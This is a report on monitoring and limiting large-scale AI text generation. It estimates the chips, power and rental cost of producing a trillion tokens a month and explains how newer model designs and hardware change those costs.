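# Monitoring and limiting large-scale AI generation

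## What large-scale generation is and who can see it

A developer trains an AI model by using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer, a program or a picture, is called inference. Large-scale generation is inference for one party at volumes that no staff of writers could match.

Text models process text as tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. A ten-thousand-word report therefore takes more than ten thousand steps.

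A total token count can mislead because it usually combines what a model reads with what it writes. An assistant that summarises a long contract may read 50,000 tokens and write 500, while a model that drafts a novel from a one-line prompt reads very little and writes a lot. Many current models also write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning takes computation to produce, like any other output, but whoever receives the final answer may never see it.

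The published totals are the companies' own counts, and none separates input from output. *I/O 2026*, by Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the volume across all of Google's products in May at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (3.2 × 10^15), up from roughly 480 trillion a year before. In October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.4 quadrillion over thirty days, through Google's application programming interfaces (APIs) alone, which outside developers use to connect their own software to Google's models. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reprinted the statement. The API figure a year earlier was 7 billion a minute, according to the quarterly series in Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenAI claimed more than 15 billion a minute for its own APIs in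 a post that The Stack dates to March 31, 2026.

A useful test case at this scale is the trillion-token month, in which one deployer (whoever runs a model, or has it run, to produce output) generates a trillion output tokens in 30 days. That is about 23 million tokens a minute, less than a thousandth of Google's API traffic.

### Four kinds of deployer

"Deployer" has a broader meaning here than in the EU AI Act or in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a classification of ways to govern AI at the point of inference. *Beyond Training* distinguishes the deployer, who serves a model, from the user, who sends it queries. Who can see the output depends on whose machines generate it and whose software runs on them, which gives four cases.

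A model provider is a company that serves a model through an interface it controls. Customers send prompts, receive the output, and typically pay by the token. Because the provider's own systems turn each prompt into an answer, the provider can access both, along with the token count, the account and the payment details. Whether it stores or reads this information depends on its policies and contracts.

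A cloud tenant rents chips from a compute provider and installs software it chooses, often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The compute provider knows whom it bills and for how many chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), but it doesn't need to know what the chips are generating. One company can be both a compute provider and a model provider. Google Cloud, for example, sells access to Gemini through an interface and also rents out accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. What it can see of a customer depends on which service the customer bought.

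A deployer that owns its data centre runs its own chips there, so no supplier is in a position to see its output. Outsiders may know that it bought the chips, and the electricity company knows how much power the site draws.

Last, a developer may use its own model internally, on rented chips or its own, and this use can be very large. In May 2026 Pichai said that Google's internal AI developer tools were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. At that rate, Google's programmers use about ninety trillion tokens a month, including input. The public knows this because Google chose to mention it in a keynote speech.

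The table gives the ordinary situation, in which no special monitoring scheme is in force.

| Deployer | Model provider | Compute provider | Chip maker or regulator | Receiving platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a model provider | Content, token counts, account and payment details | Chip-hours and power for the model provider as a whole, all customers mixed | Nothing about the single customer | Content that the customer publishes or sends |
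| Tenant who rents chips | Nobody in this role | Chip-hours, power, billing details; no content | Nothing, unless the compute provider has a duty to report | Content that the tenant publishes or sends |
| Owner of a data centre | Nobody in this role | Nobody in this role | Chip sales; whatever the law makes the owner report | Content that the owner publishes or sends |
| Developer using its own model | The developer itself | Chip-hours and power if the chips are rented; otherwise nobody | Whatever the developer reports | Often nothing, since the output stays inside |

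The model provider and the platform that receives the output can both see the content, but the platform sees less. A social network or mail service gets the finished text without the drafts or reasoning, and may have no way to tell from the text which machine produced it or for whom. Watermarks partly solve this problem. By May 2026, SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for generated media, had been added to more than one hundred billion images and videos, Pichai said, and OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting it. He added that the method only works at scale if more companies mark their own output. A deployer who runs an open-weight model on its own chips can leave the watermark out.

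*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what compute providers, in the middle of the chain, could contribute to AI regulation with the data they already hold. This includes at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The paper concludes that providers could probably use this data to distinguish some kinds of job, such as training and inference, and to work out how much computation a job has consumed. They could not answer more detailed questions, such as which data went into a training run, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

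Heim and colleagues made that judgement about feasibility with very large customers in mind, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A trillion tokens of output may cost much less. They also excluded services that sell access to a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider, so their argument mostly doesn't apply to the first row of the table. They did want to cover the last row, and wrote that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its use of computing power as internal.

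Any of these views could be widened, but doing so would have drawbacks. Ansari points out that monitoring every query directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. In practice, checks on who is training a model involve a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them written by programs.

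### Why anyone would want to detect or limit volume

The parties in the table have different reasons to care about large-scale generation. Model developers worry about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation requires many outputs, which a rival may collect through many accounts at once. Platforms and the public worry about spam and influence campaigns, in which each message may be harmless but the volume causes harm. Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips have reason to ask whether buyers who cannot import the chips are renting them abroad or buying the output instead. Limited capacity is another reason. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) described Google as still "supply constrained" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and when chips are short, one customer's burst of requests leaves less capacity for others.

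There is also a reason that concerns the power of the models themselves: a deployer can get better answers out of the same model by spending more computation on each one. Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for the exchange. Count both training and inference in orders of magnitude, that is, in factors of ten. Then

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training + 0.7 × orders of inference.

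If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) uses ten thousand times the usual computation on each task, it should perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. This is because increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude counts as increasing training compute by 2.8 orders. Legal thresholds based only on training compute do not account for this gain.

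The rule's 0.7 is a round value from within a range, since the older studies behind it found that a tenfold increase in inference often did as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training. Ord notes that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which more computation doesn't help, though he adds that developers were raising those plateaus quickly. The gains are largest where someone can check a solution objectively, as in parts of mathematics and programming. So the rule doesn't give a fixed amount of inference for each level of capability, but it does support the weaker claim that, for some tasks, limiting inference limits what a model can do.

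Where the extra inference takes place also affects how much of it outsiders can see. If deployers use it for their own tasks, the work can be spread over many sites, as Ord observes, and a government that watches only the largest data centres will miss some of it. A developer can also use it in its own training programme, by having a model generate large amounts of text and training the next model on the best of it. This use falls in the bottom row of the table, where outsiders see least.

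None of these reasons makes high volume suspicious in itself, because most heavy use is ordinary business. According to Pichai, by July 2026 nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the preceding year, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion. He did not name them, but the corporate Gemini users he mentioned in the same remarks included PepsiCo, HSBC and Macy's. In May he had said that "top companies" used about a trillion tokens a day, by which he seems to mean a trillion each. If so, each of them uses more in two days than many of those 500 customers use in a year. Some advertising use would also look much like a spam operation without the context. Google's Gemini models generated more than 1.5 billion advertising assets in the third quarter of 2026, an executive said on the earnings call covered in AdExchanger's *Google Earned More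 Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

Suppose five of the 500 customers that use at least a trillion tokens a year were copying a model. An alarm set at a trillion tokens would flag all five, along with 495 innocent firms. Lowering the threshold to 100 billion tokens would flag about 1,500 more firms.

Some abuse is also easy to miss because it uses few tokens. A million social media posts of fifty tokens each come to fifty million tokens, which Google's APIs process in about a tenth of a second. Even if an influence campaign generated ten drafts of every post, its usage would not stand out from that of a medium-sized business. Volume is a fair signal of distillation, heavy use of inference to gain capability, and strain on shared capacity. It is a poor signal of influence campaigns for the model provider, and the platform that receives the posts is better placed to notice them.

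### Measuring, attributing, restricting

This report distinguishes three tasks. Measuring means finding out how much a deployer generates, in tokens if possible and otherwise in chip-hours. Attributing means linking that volume to a person, a firm or a state. Restricting means keeping it below a limit, through a cap, a refusal or a rule with penalties.

A party that is good at one of these may be bad at another. A model provider can count tokens exactly because it bills by the token, but it may not know that forty of its accounts belong to the same customer. A cap per account would then allow that customer forty times the cap. A compute provider has a contract with whoever rents a thousand chips and can switch them off, but it cannot convert chip-hours into tokens without knowing which model is running and how efficiently. A receiving platform can block an account that posts too much, but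 this does not stop the deployer's machines from generating more. For the owner of a data centre, all three tasks depend on what the owner is willing to disclose or what outsiders can compel or infer.

Ansari divides the field similarly, into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates twenty mechanisms for readiness. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. This rating means only that the basis exists at a major provider, which is little evidence that the mechanism would withstand someone trying to defeat it. When Ansari tests the mechanisms against different adversaries, the readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, with a second rater on seven of the twenty, and they draw on evidence from commercial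 providers. Ansari considers open-weight models on private hardware only as a limit on coverage, so the mechanisms probably work less well against the owner of a data centre than the ratings suggest.

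## How many chips and how much money a given volume takes

Converting chip-hours into tokens requires an estimate of how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is convenient for making this estimate. It is no longer a leading model, but chip makers still use it as a benchmark, and DeepSeek has disclosed how many chips the company needed to serve it.

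Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds. If the deployer works at a steady pace, the trillion-token month comes to about 386,000 output tokens a second.

### The computation behind a token

To produce one token, a model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations, so the usual estimate is 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, and many large models leave most of theirs idle at each step. DeepSeek V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). For a trillion tokens that gives

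2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens takes 0.74% of that, so a deployer producing a trillion tokens a month would need about eleven years to reach 10^25 FLOP through output alone.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones and blends in information from them. In a standard design this costs roughly

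4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

in FLOP, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. With 60 layers and a width of 7,000, each earlier token adds 1.7 million FLOP. In DeepSeek's own service in early 2025, the model had on average 4,989 earlier tokens to look back on, according to the company's disclosure, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints. At that length, attention would add about 8 billion FLOP to the 74 billion from the parameters. DeepSeek's attention differs from the standard design, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 2-FLOP rule is adequate for texts of a few thousand tokens.

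Attention can take most of the computation when texts are very long. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor on a million-token text, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters alone take 98 billion FLOP per token, so its predecessor must have needed at least 363 billion at that length. If the predecessor had 37 billion active parameters, as V3 does, at least about four-fifths of its computation went into attention.

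Processing prompts also takes computation. On the day DeepSeek described, its models received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system reused stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left about 1.6 input tokens to compute for every output token. At that ratio, the trillion-token month takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, still only 2% of the EU figure.

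### Why FLOP alone do not give the chip count

Measured speeds suggest that generating 386,000 tokens a second takes about 55 of NVIDIA's B200 chips. The chip's rated speed implies only three, because the parameter rule gives about 2.9 × 10^16 operations a second for this volume, and NVIDIA rates each chip at roughly 10^16 operations a second for the four-bit numbers that many operators use in inference.

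The gap arises mostly because writing an answer strains a chip differently from reading a prompt. A chip has the whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. It has to write the answer one token at a time. For every token, it fetches the active parameters from memory again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle while the data arrives. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, from a research firm that runs public benchmarks of AI chips, describes reading as limited mainly by computation and writing by memory.

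The developers of vLLM (2026), free software for running models, measured R1's speed on NVIDIA's GB300. A single chip processed 22,476 prompt tokens a second when it did nothing else. When it handled prompts of 2,000 tokens and also generated answers of 1,000, the reported speed was 3,072 tokens a second. That figure probably counts only output tokens, because the matching figure for a sister model is explicitly for output only.

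Operators make up for slow memory by batching, or working on many requests at once. The chip can then use each parameter it fetches for every request in the batch. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a server that handles only one request at a time. The server has eight B200 chips and can move 64 terabytes a second from memory. GLM-5, an open-weight model about as large as R1, needs 21 gigabytes of parameters for each token, so the server could write at most about 3,000 tokens a second. Specialised software has reached about 500, though with eight-bit numbers, which double the amount to fetch. At that speed, generating a trillion tokens in a month would take about 770 servers, or 6,200 chips.

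Aleph Alpha points out that the requests in a large batch together use nearly all of the model's parameters. Each step therefore requires fetching close to 671 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. At four bits each, that is about 335 gigabytes, or a third of a gigabyte per token when split across a thousand requests. The key-value cache can't be split in the same way because each request has its own, so long texts leave room for fewer requests in a batch.

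Batching makes each user wait longer for the next token because the chip is serving other users at the same time. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

The number of chips needed also isn't proportional to FLOP across models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, so by the 2-FLOP rule it needs a seventh of R1's computation per token. But in NVIDIA's published benchmark results, a GB300 chip ran gpt-oss-120B only 1.8 times as fast as it ran R1. The two tests use different questions, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 1.8 and 7.

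### The trillion-token month in chips, power and money

Those results come from MLPerf, a set of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs under fixed rules. NVIDIA retrieved the latest round's results on September 16, 2026, according to its *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The R1 test consists of problems in mathematics, science and programming. In the setting for ordinary online service, the system must begin its answer within two seconds and then average no more than 80 milliseconds per token.

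Under those conditions a server with eight B200 chips produced 56,121 tokens a second, or 7,015 per chip. Dividing 386,000 by 7,015 gives 55 chips. The GB300, tested in a system of 288 chips, would also need 55. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, would need 24, though that result is a preview submission. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the totals include the prompts, but R1's answers are long and the questions short, so the difference should be small. It matters more that companies tune their systems carefully for these tests and run them at full load.

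The 55 chips needed to generate a trillion tokens in a month would fit in one standard GB300 rack, which holds 72. SemiAnalysis publishes speeds both per chip and per megawatt. Dividing the per-chip speed by the per-megawatt speed gives about 2.1 kilowatts for each GB300, which probably includes a share of the power for the rack and cooling. The 55 chips would draw around 116 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes, and use 83,000 kilowatt-hours over the month. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $8,000.

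Renting the chips costs much more. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price for a B200 to $8.50 an hour from October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, 55 chips for 720 hours cost $337,000. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* calculates the cost per million tokens by dividing the hourly price by 3,600, then by the tokens per second, and multiplying by a million. At the Nebius price, that comes to 34 cents per million output tokens. The total bill is far below the tens of millions of dollars that Heim and colleagues had in mind.

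Chip rental prices can change quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which would make the bill $377,000. B200 rents had already risen 120% between January and the autumn, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so a deployer could have rented the same machines in January for less than half as much. Buyers too have trouble converting between chip-hours and tokens, and S&P Global Energy now publishes daily prices for chip capacity in dollars per chip-hour and per million output tokens.

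A customer of a model provider pays by the token instead. A trillion output tokens a month costs $2 million at $2 per million tokens, and $20 million at a list price of $20 per million. The higher figure is about sixty times the rent for running R1, but the customer may be getting a much better model, so the difference isn't all profit.

DeepSeek's disclosure allows a check against real traffic, though on older hardware. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips, according to Atlas Cloud. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for export to China. Each server could write about 14,800 tokens a second or read 73,700, counting input tokens whose results were already stored. At those speeds, writing a trillion tokens in a month takes 26 servers, and reading the input takes another 19 at DeepSeek's ratio of input to output,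 for a total of 45 servers, or 360 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the chips cost $518,000 for the month. If DeepSeek had charged every user R1's list price at the time, which was $2.19 per million output tokens plus a smaller charge for input, the same traffic would have brought in $3.3 million.

Outsiders have come close to DeepSeek's speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server of eight H100 chips, for prompts of 2,000 tokens. The MLPerf results are similar. In NVIDIA's September 2025 results for the test with no limit on delay, the H200, a chip of the same generation with more memory, produced 1,253 tokens a second. At that speed, the same volume would take 308 chips. So the MLPerf figures don't seem wildly optimistic, at least for an operator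 as skilled as DeepSeek.

### What moves the estimate

The figure of 55 chips assumes short prompts and users who accept slow responses. The table shows how it changes under other conditions with the same model. The figures for longer prompts come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, which use 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The published speeds count both, so only a ninth of each is output. The rents assume $9.50 per chip-hour, Nebius's price for the B300, a close relative of the GB300.

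| Measurement | Chip | Input per output token | Speed for each user (tokens a second) | Output per chip (tokens a second) | Chips for the trillion-token month | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GB300 | Short questions | No minimum | 9,393 | 41 | $0.3 million |
| NVIDIA | GB300 | Short questions | At least 12.5 | 7,042 | 55 | $0.4 million |
| NVIDIA | GB300 | Short questions | At least 67 | 3,612 | 107 | $0.7 million |
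| vLLM | GB300 | 2 | Not stated | 3,072 | 126 | $0.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 | 8 | 95 | 1,372 | 281 | $1.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis | B300 | 8 | 50 | 198 | 1,952 | $13.4 million |
| SemiAnalysis | GB300 | 8 | 240 | 107 | 3,613 | $24.7 million |

The gap between the B300 and the GB300 comes more from the set-up than from the chip. The GB300 run used four-bit numbers and the B300 run used eight-bit ones, and a GB300 rack links its 72 chips closely enough to share one very large batch. The GB300 counts with long prompts may also be too low, because SemiAnalysis notes that when some chips only read prompts and others only write output, it divides costs by the number of chips of one kind rather than by the total.

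Handling more requests at once greatly lowers the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists the GB300's cost as 6.2 cents per million tokens, counting both input and output, when the system handles about 1,780 requests at once, and $2.28 when it handles about 24. At those rates, generating a trillion output tokens from eight trillion input tokens would cost $560,000 with the larger batch and $20.5 million with the smaller one. These costs appear to assume about $2.30 a chip-hour, which is closer to what a large cloud company pays for its own chips than to what it charges customers. Renting the chips at Nebius's rates would cost about four times as much.

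Prompts can be far longer than 8,000 tokens. In the recorded coding-agent sessions that SemiAnalysis replays for its newer benchmark, the median request has 140,000 input tokens. An agent sends almost the same text again with each step, so the system can in principle take about 99% of it from storage. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a price of less than one cent per million tokens for such traffic, while its *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* gives 30 cents for ordinary chat. The two figures use different chips and pricing assumptions, but the main reason for the gap is that the system has already processed most of the agent's tokens. If an agent wrote 1,000 tokens for every 140,000 it read, a trillion output tokens would come with 140 trillion input tokens, and together they would cost about $1.3 million.

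The trillion-token month includes hidden reasoning. Suppose a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token in its answer. A platform that received all the answers would receive 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the total. If the deployer wanted a trillion tokens of finished text, it would need ten times as many machines, or about 550 B200 chips, which would rent for $3.4 million.

An outside observer has to estimate the volume from the chips used. Suppose a compute provider's records show that a tenant used 100 GB300 chips for thirty days. If the tenant ran R1 at full load on short questions, it produced about 2.4 trillion tokens. If it served long prompts at 240 tokens a second per user, it produced 28 billion, nearly ninety times fewer. With gpt-oss-120B it could have produced 4.3 trillion. The provider ordinarily doesn't know which model ran, the numerical precision, the length of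 the prompts, how much of them came from storage, the batch size or how much of the output was reasoning. It may not know whether the chips were busy all month.

Someone who wants a trillion tokens as cheaply as possible has no reason to pay for 240 tokens a second per user, and will choose large batches. For R1 on GB300 chips, that still leaves a range of roughly 40 to 280 chips, depending mainly on the prompts. Chip-hours are more useful for setting an upper limit on how many tokens a tenant could generate, since the tenant can't do much better than the fastest speed anyone has measured for the smallest model that would serve its purpose. This limit needs regular updating because measured speeds increase. In September 2025 the best MLPerf result for R1 on a GB300 was 5,842 tokens a second, according to NVIDIA, and a year later the same chip reached 9,393.

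## How cheaper model designs and hardware change the cost

A deployer who set out today to generate a trillion tokens in a month would probably choose a newer model than DeepSeek-R1. Since January 2025, developers have changed how many parameters a model uses for each token, how much it stores about earlier text, and how many tokens it writes at a time. Each change makes some tokens cheaper, but its effect on the cost of a trillion tokens depends on which part of the work it shortens.

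A model writes in steps, and in each step every request in the batch normally gains one token. Two times matter:

memory time = (bytes of parameters + requests × bytes of cache per request) ÷ memory speed

arithmetic time = requests × operations per token ÷ arithmetic speed

A chip can calculate while it fetches data, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two, and speeding up the other saves almost no time. When a model processes a prompt, calculation is usually slower.

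### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model splits most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This is why R1 leaves most of its parameters idle for any one token. Mistral (2025), a French developer, reports that its Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Its replacement, Mistral Large 4, has about 1.05 trillion, of which 49 billion are active.

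By the rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter, Large 4 takes 98 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would take 2.1 trillion. Large 4 still takes a third more operations per token than R1. Mistral used the design to build a bigger model, and a deployer who switched from R1 to Large 4 would pay for more arithmetic per token.

The saving also applies only to the arithmetic. The chips must still hold all the experts, which for Large 4 takes about 525 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A large batch of requests uses nearly all of these experts, and tokens have to move between chips to reach them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the models of that name, describes software that starts calculating for some experts while tokens for others are still in transit. For general inference, this software ran 1.5 to 1.73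 times as fast as good software without the overlap.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Mixture-of-experts models mostly gave the best score for the money at moderate and high cost, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest accuracy. The paper suggests that experts stop being useful below a certain size. It also notes that the mixture-of-experts models in its sample are often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

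A deployer can save more by picking a smaller model. DeepSeek's V4 comes in a Pro version with 49 billion active parameters and a Flash version with 13 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash matches Pro on reasoning tests when allowed to write more reasoning first, but it knows fewer facts and does worse on the hardest agent tasks, which involve many steps with software tools. By the parameter rule, Flash would have to write 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro to use as much compute.

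### Compressed caches and sparse attention

The key-value cache normally holds an entry for every earlier token in every layer. The V4 models merge the entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers, a small scoring network then ranks the merged entries, and the model reads only those with the highest scores. This sparse attention cuts the operations per token as well as the bytes. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. The most recent tokens also keep their full entries, so the model doesn't lose nearby detail.

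On a million-token text, V4 Pro's cache takes a tenth of the space its predecessor's did, and about 2% of what a common attention design would take. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model that DeepSeek released in September, describes a further reduction. Groups of layers share one set of entries instead of each layer keeping its own, and the model stores most of the cache as four-bit numbers. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for V4 Flash and 1/437 of that for DeepSeek's first model.

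A smaller cache allows larger batches. Suppose a group of chips has 100 gigabytes free for caches, and each request is 140,000 tokens long, the median in the coding-agent sessions described earlier. With V4.1-Flash, each request needs about 125 megabytes of cache, so around 800 fit at once. About 200 would fit with V4 Flash, and only one with the cache of DeepSeek's first model.

V4.1-Flash also processes prompts with about half the usual computation. A prompt passes in full through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The model computes the long-range cache entries for the other 20 from the output of the first 20. It therefore activates 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. The computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

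These savings matter most for agents. SemiAnalysis explains that agents reuse so much earlier text that operators have to move caches between machines, and move some from the chips' fast memory to ordinary memory or disks. Benchmarks built on single questions don't include this work.

It is hard to tell how much the compression reduces quality. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better than V4 Flash, but the newer model has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on more text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a smaller cache. The loss of flexibility is clearer, because the developer has to build this kind of attention into the model and train with it, so a deployer can't simply add it to R1.

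Linear-attention and state-space layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that they update with every token, so the work per token is the same after a million tokens as after ten. Because the summary has to discard something, models built only from these layers tend to be poor at recalling an exact name or number from much earlier in the text. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep some ordinary attention layers. If one layer in four uses ordinary attention, the growing part of the cache shrinks to about a quarter of its usual size.

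### Low-precision numbers

Storing a number in four bits instead of eight halves the bytes that a chip must fetch. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so these formats add a scale shared by a group of numbers. V4.1-Flash stores its cached numbers in groups of sixteen, with one eight-bit scale per group, which comes to 4.5 bits per number.

Using fewer bits doesn't always make the arithmetic faster. The V4 models store their experts in four bits, which saves memory, but multiply them by eight-bit values. Current chips have the same peak speed for these mixed multiplications as for pure eight-bit ones. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could, in theory, be a third more efficient at the mixed multiplications.

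Rounding loses information, so DeepSeek trains its models with the rounding in place to help them adapt to it. It describes the resulting loss as marginal. For V4.1-Flash, it still kept the cache of the most recent tokens at eight bits because that part is sensitive to rounding. A deployer can also round an existing model without retraining it, which is easier but usually reduces accuracy more.

### Writing several tokens at once

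In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and adds a token of its own. Suppose the draft model makes five guesses, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. A pass then yields on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.7 tokens.

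The chip fetches the parameters once for every 3.7 tokens instead of once per token. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output is statistically the same as if the large model had written every token. But the large model processes six positions to produce those 3.7 tokens, which raises the arithmetic per token by about 60%.

That trade works well when the arithmetic hardware would otherwise sit idle, and less well when many users share the chip. The speculative decoder in V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens at once and estimates how likely each is to pass the check. A scheduler then sets how many to check for each request, depending on how busy the system is.

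Text diffusion models have no fixed writing order within a block of text. The model starts with a block of blanks, predicts every position at once, keeps its most confident predictions, and repeats the process until the block is full. If a block of 32 tokens takes eight passes, each pass yields an average of four tokens, but the model has computed all 32 positions eight times. Like speculative decoding, this method reduces fetches but requires more arithmetic. It also affects quality, because tokens chosen in the same pass are predicted independently of each other and may not fit together. Using fewer passes speeds up generation but makes such mismatches more likely.

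### Chips built for inference

A chip designer who doesn't need to support training can concentrate on memory speed. Companies such as Cerebras and Groq keep the parameters in memory on the chip, which is much faster than the memory stacks next to an ordinary accelerator. But on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte, so a large model needs either many chips or very large ones. If each chip held one gigabyte, one copy of R1 at four bits per parameter would need about 335 chips.

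The main benefit of inference chips is speed for each user, which matters little to a deployer who wants a trillion cheap tokens and can work in large batches. Outsiders who know only an inference chip's arithmetic speed, the quantity that export rules emphasise, would underestimate how many tokens it can generate.

### Why the savings do not multiply

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink a cache: smaller entries, fewer entries per text, and fewer layers with their own entries. The savings multiply, so halving all three would shrink the cache to an eighth of its size. The cost of a token would not fall as far, because the cache accounts for only part of it.

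Suppose a writing step takes 10 milliseconds, of which the chip spends 6 fetching parameters and 4 fetching caches. Sharing cache entries between layers would cut the caches to a quarter of their original size, as would merging neighbouring tokens. Either change alone would shorten the step to 7 milliseconds, making it 1.43 times as fast. Both together would shorten it to 6.25 milliseconds, or 1.6 times as fast, because the second change reduces only the 1 millisecond of cache fetching that remains after the first. Multiplying the two separate gains would overstate the combined speedup as 2.04 times.

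The operator can recover some of the difference by using the freed memory for more requests, which spreads the 6 milliseconds over more tokens. This works until the arithmetic becomes the slower step. Batching, speculative decoding and diffusion all use the same idle arithmetic capacity, so an operator who has used most of it for one gains little from adding the others.

The bill for a coding agent shows the same limit. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and spending of such agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model:

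| | New input | Input from cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, low reasoning effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Spending, low reasoning effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Tokens, maximum effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Spending, maximum effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

An output token costs about five times as much as a new input token and about fifty times as much as a cached one. If a provider halved its price for new input, perhaps because a design like V4.1-Flash had halved the work of processing it, the customer would save about 10% at low effort and 6% at maximum effort.

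### How fast prices have fallen

Prices give some idea of the combined effect of changes in design and hardware, although they also include the seller's margin. Published estimates of how much prices fall each year differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because they hold different factors constant.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match scores earlier models had reached. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, when the cheapest match was a model called Phi 4. Epoch AI's fitted trend for this case was a 40-fold fall per year, and its trends across all cases ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. It cautioned that the fastest falls came from the most recent year, so it was less clear that they would persist. The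 data run from April 2023 to March 2025.

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their prices. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They give three reasons why this rate is so much lower than Epoch AI's: newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens; their data begin later; and their data cover many more models per benchmark. The rate also varied widely around the average, with the cost falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

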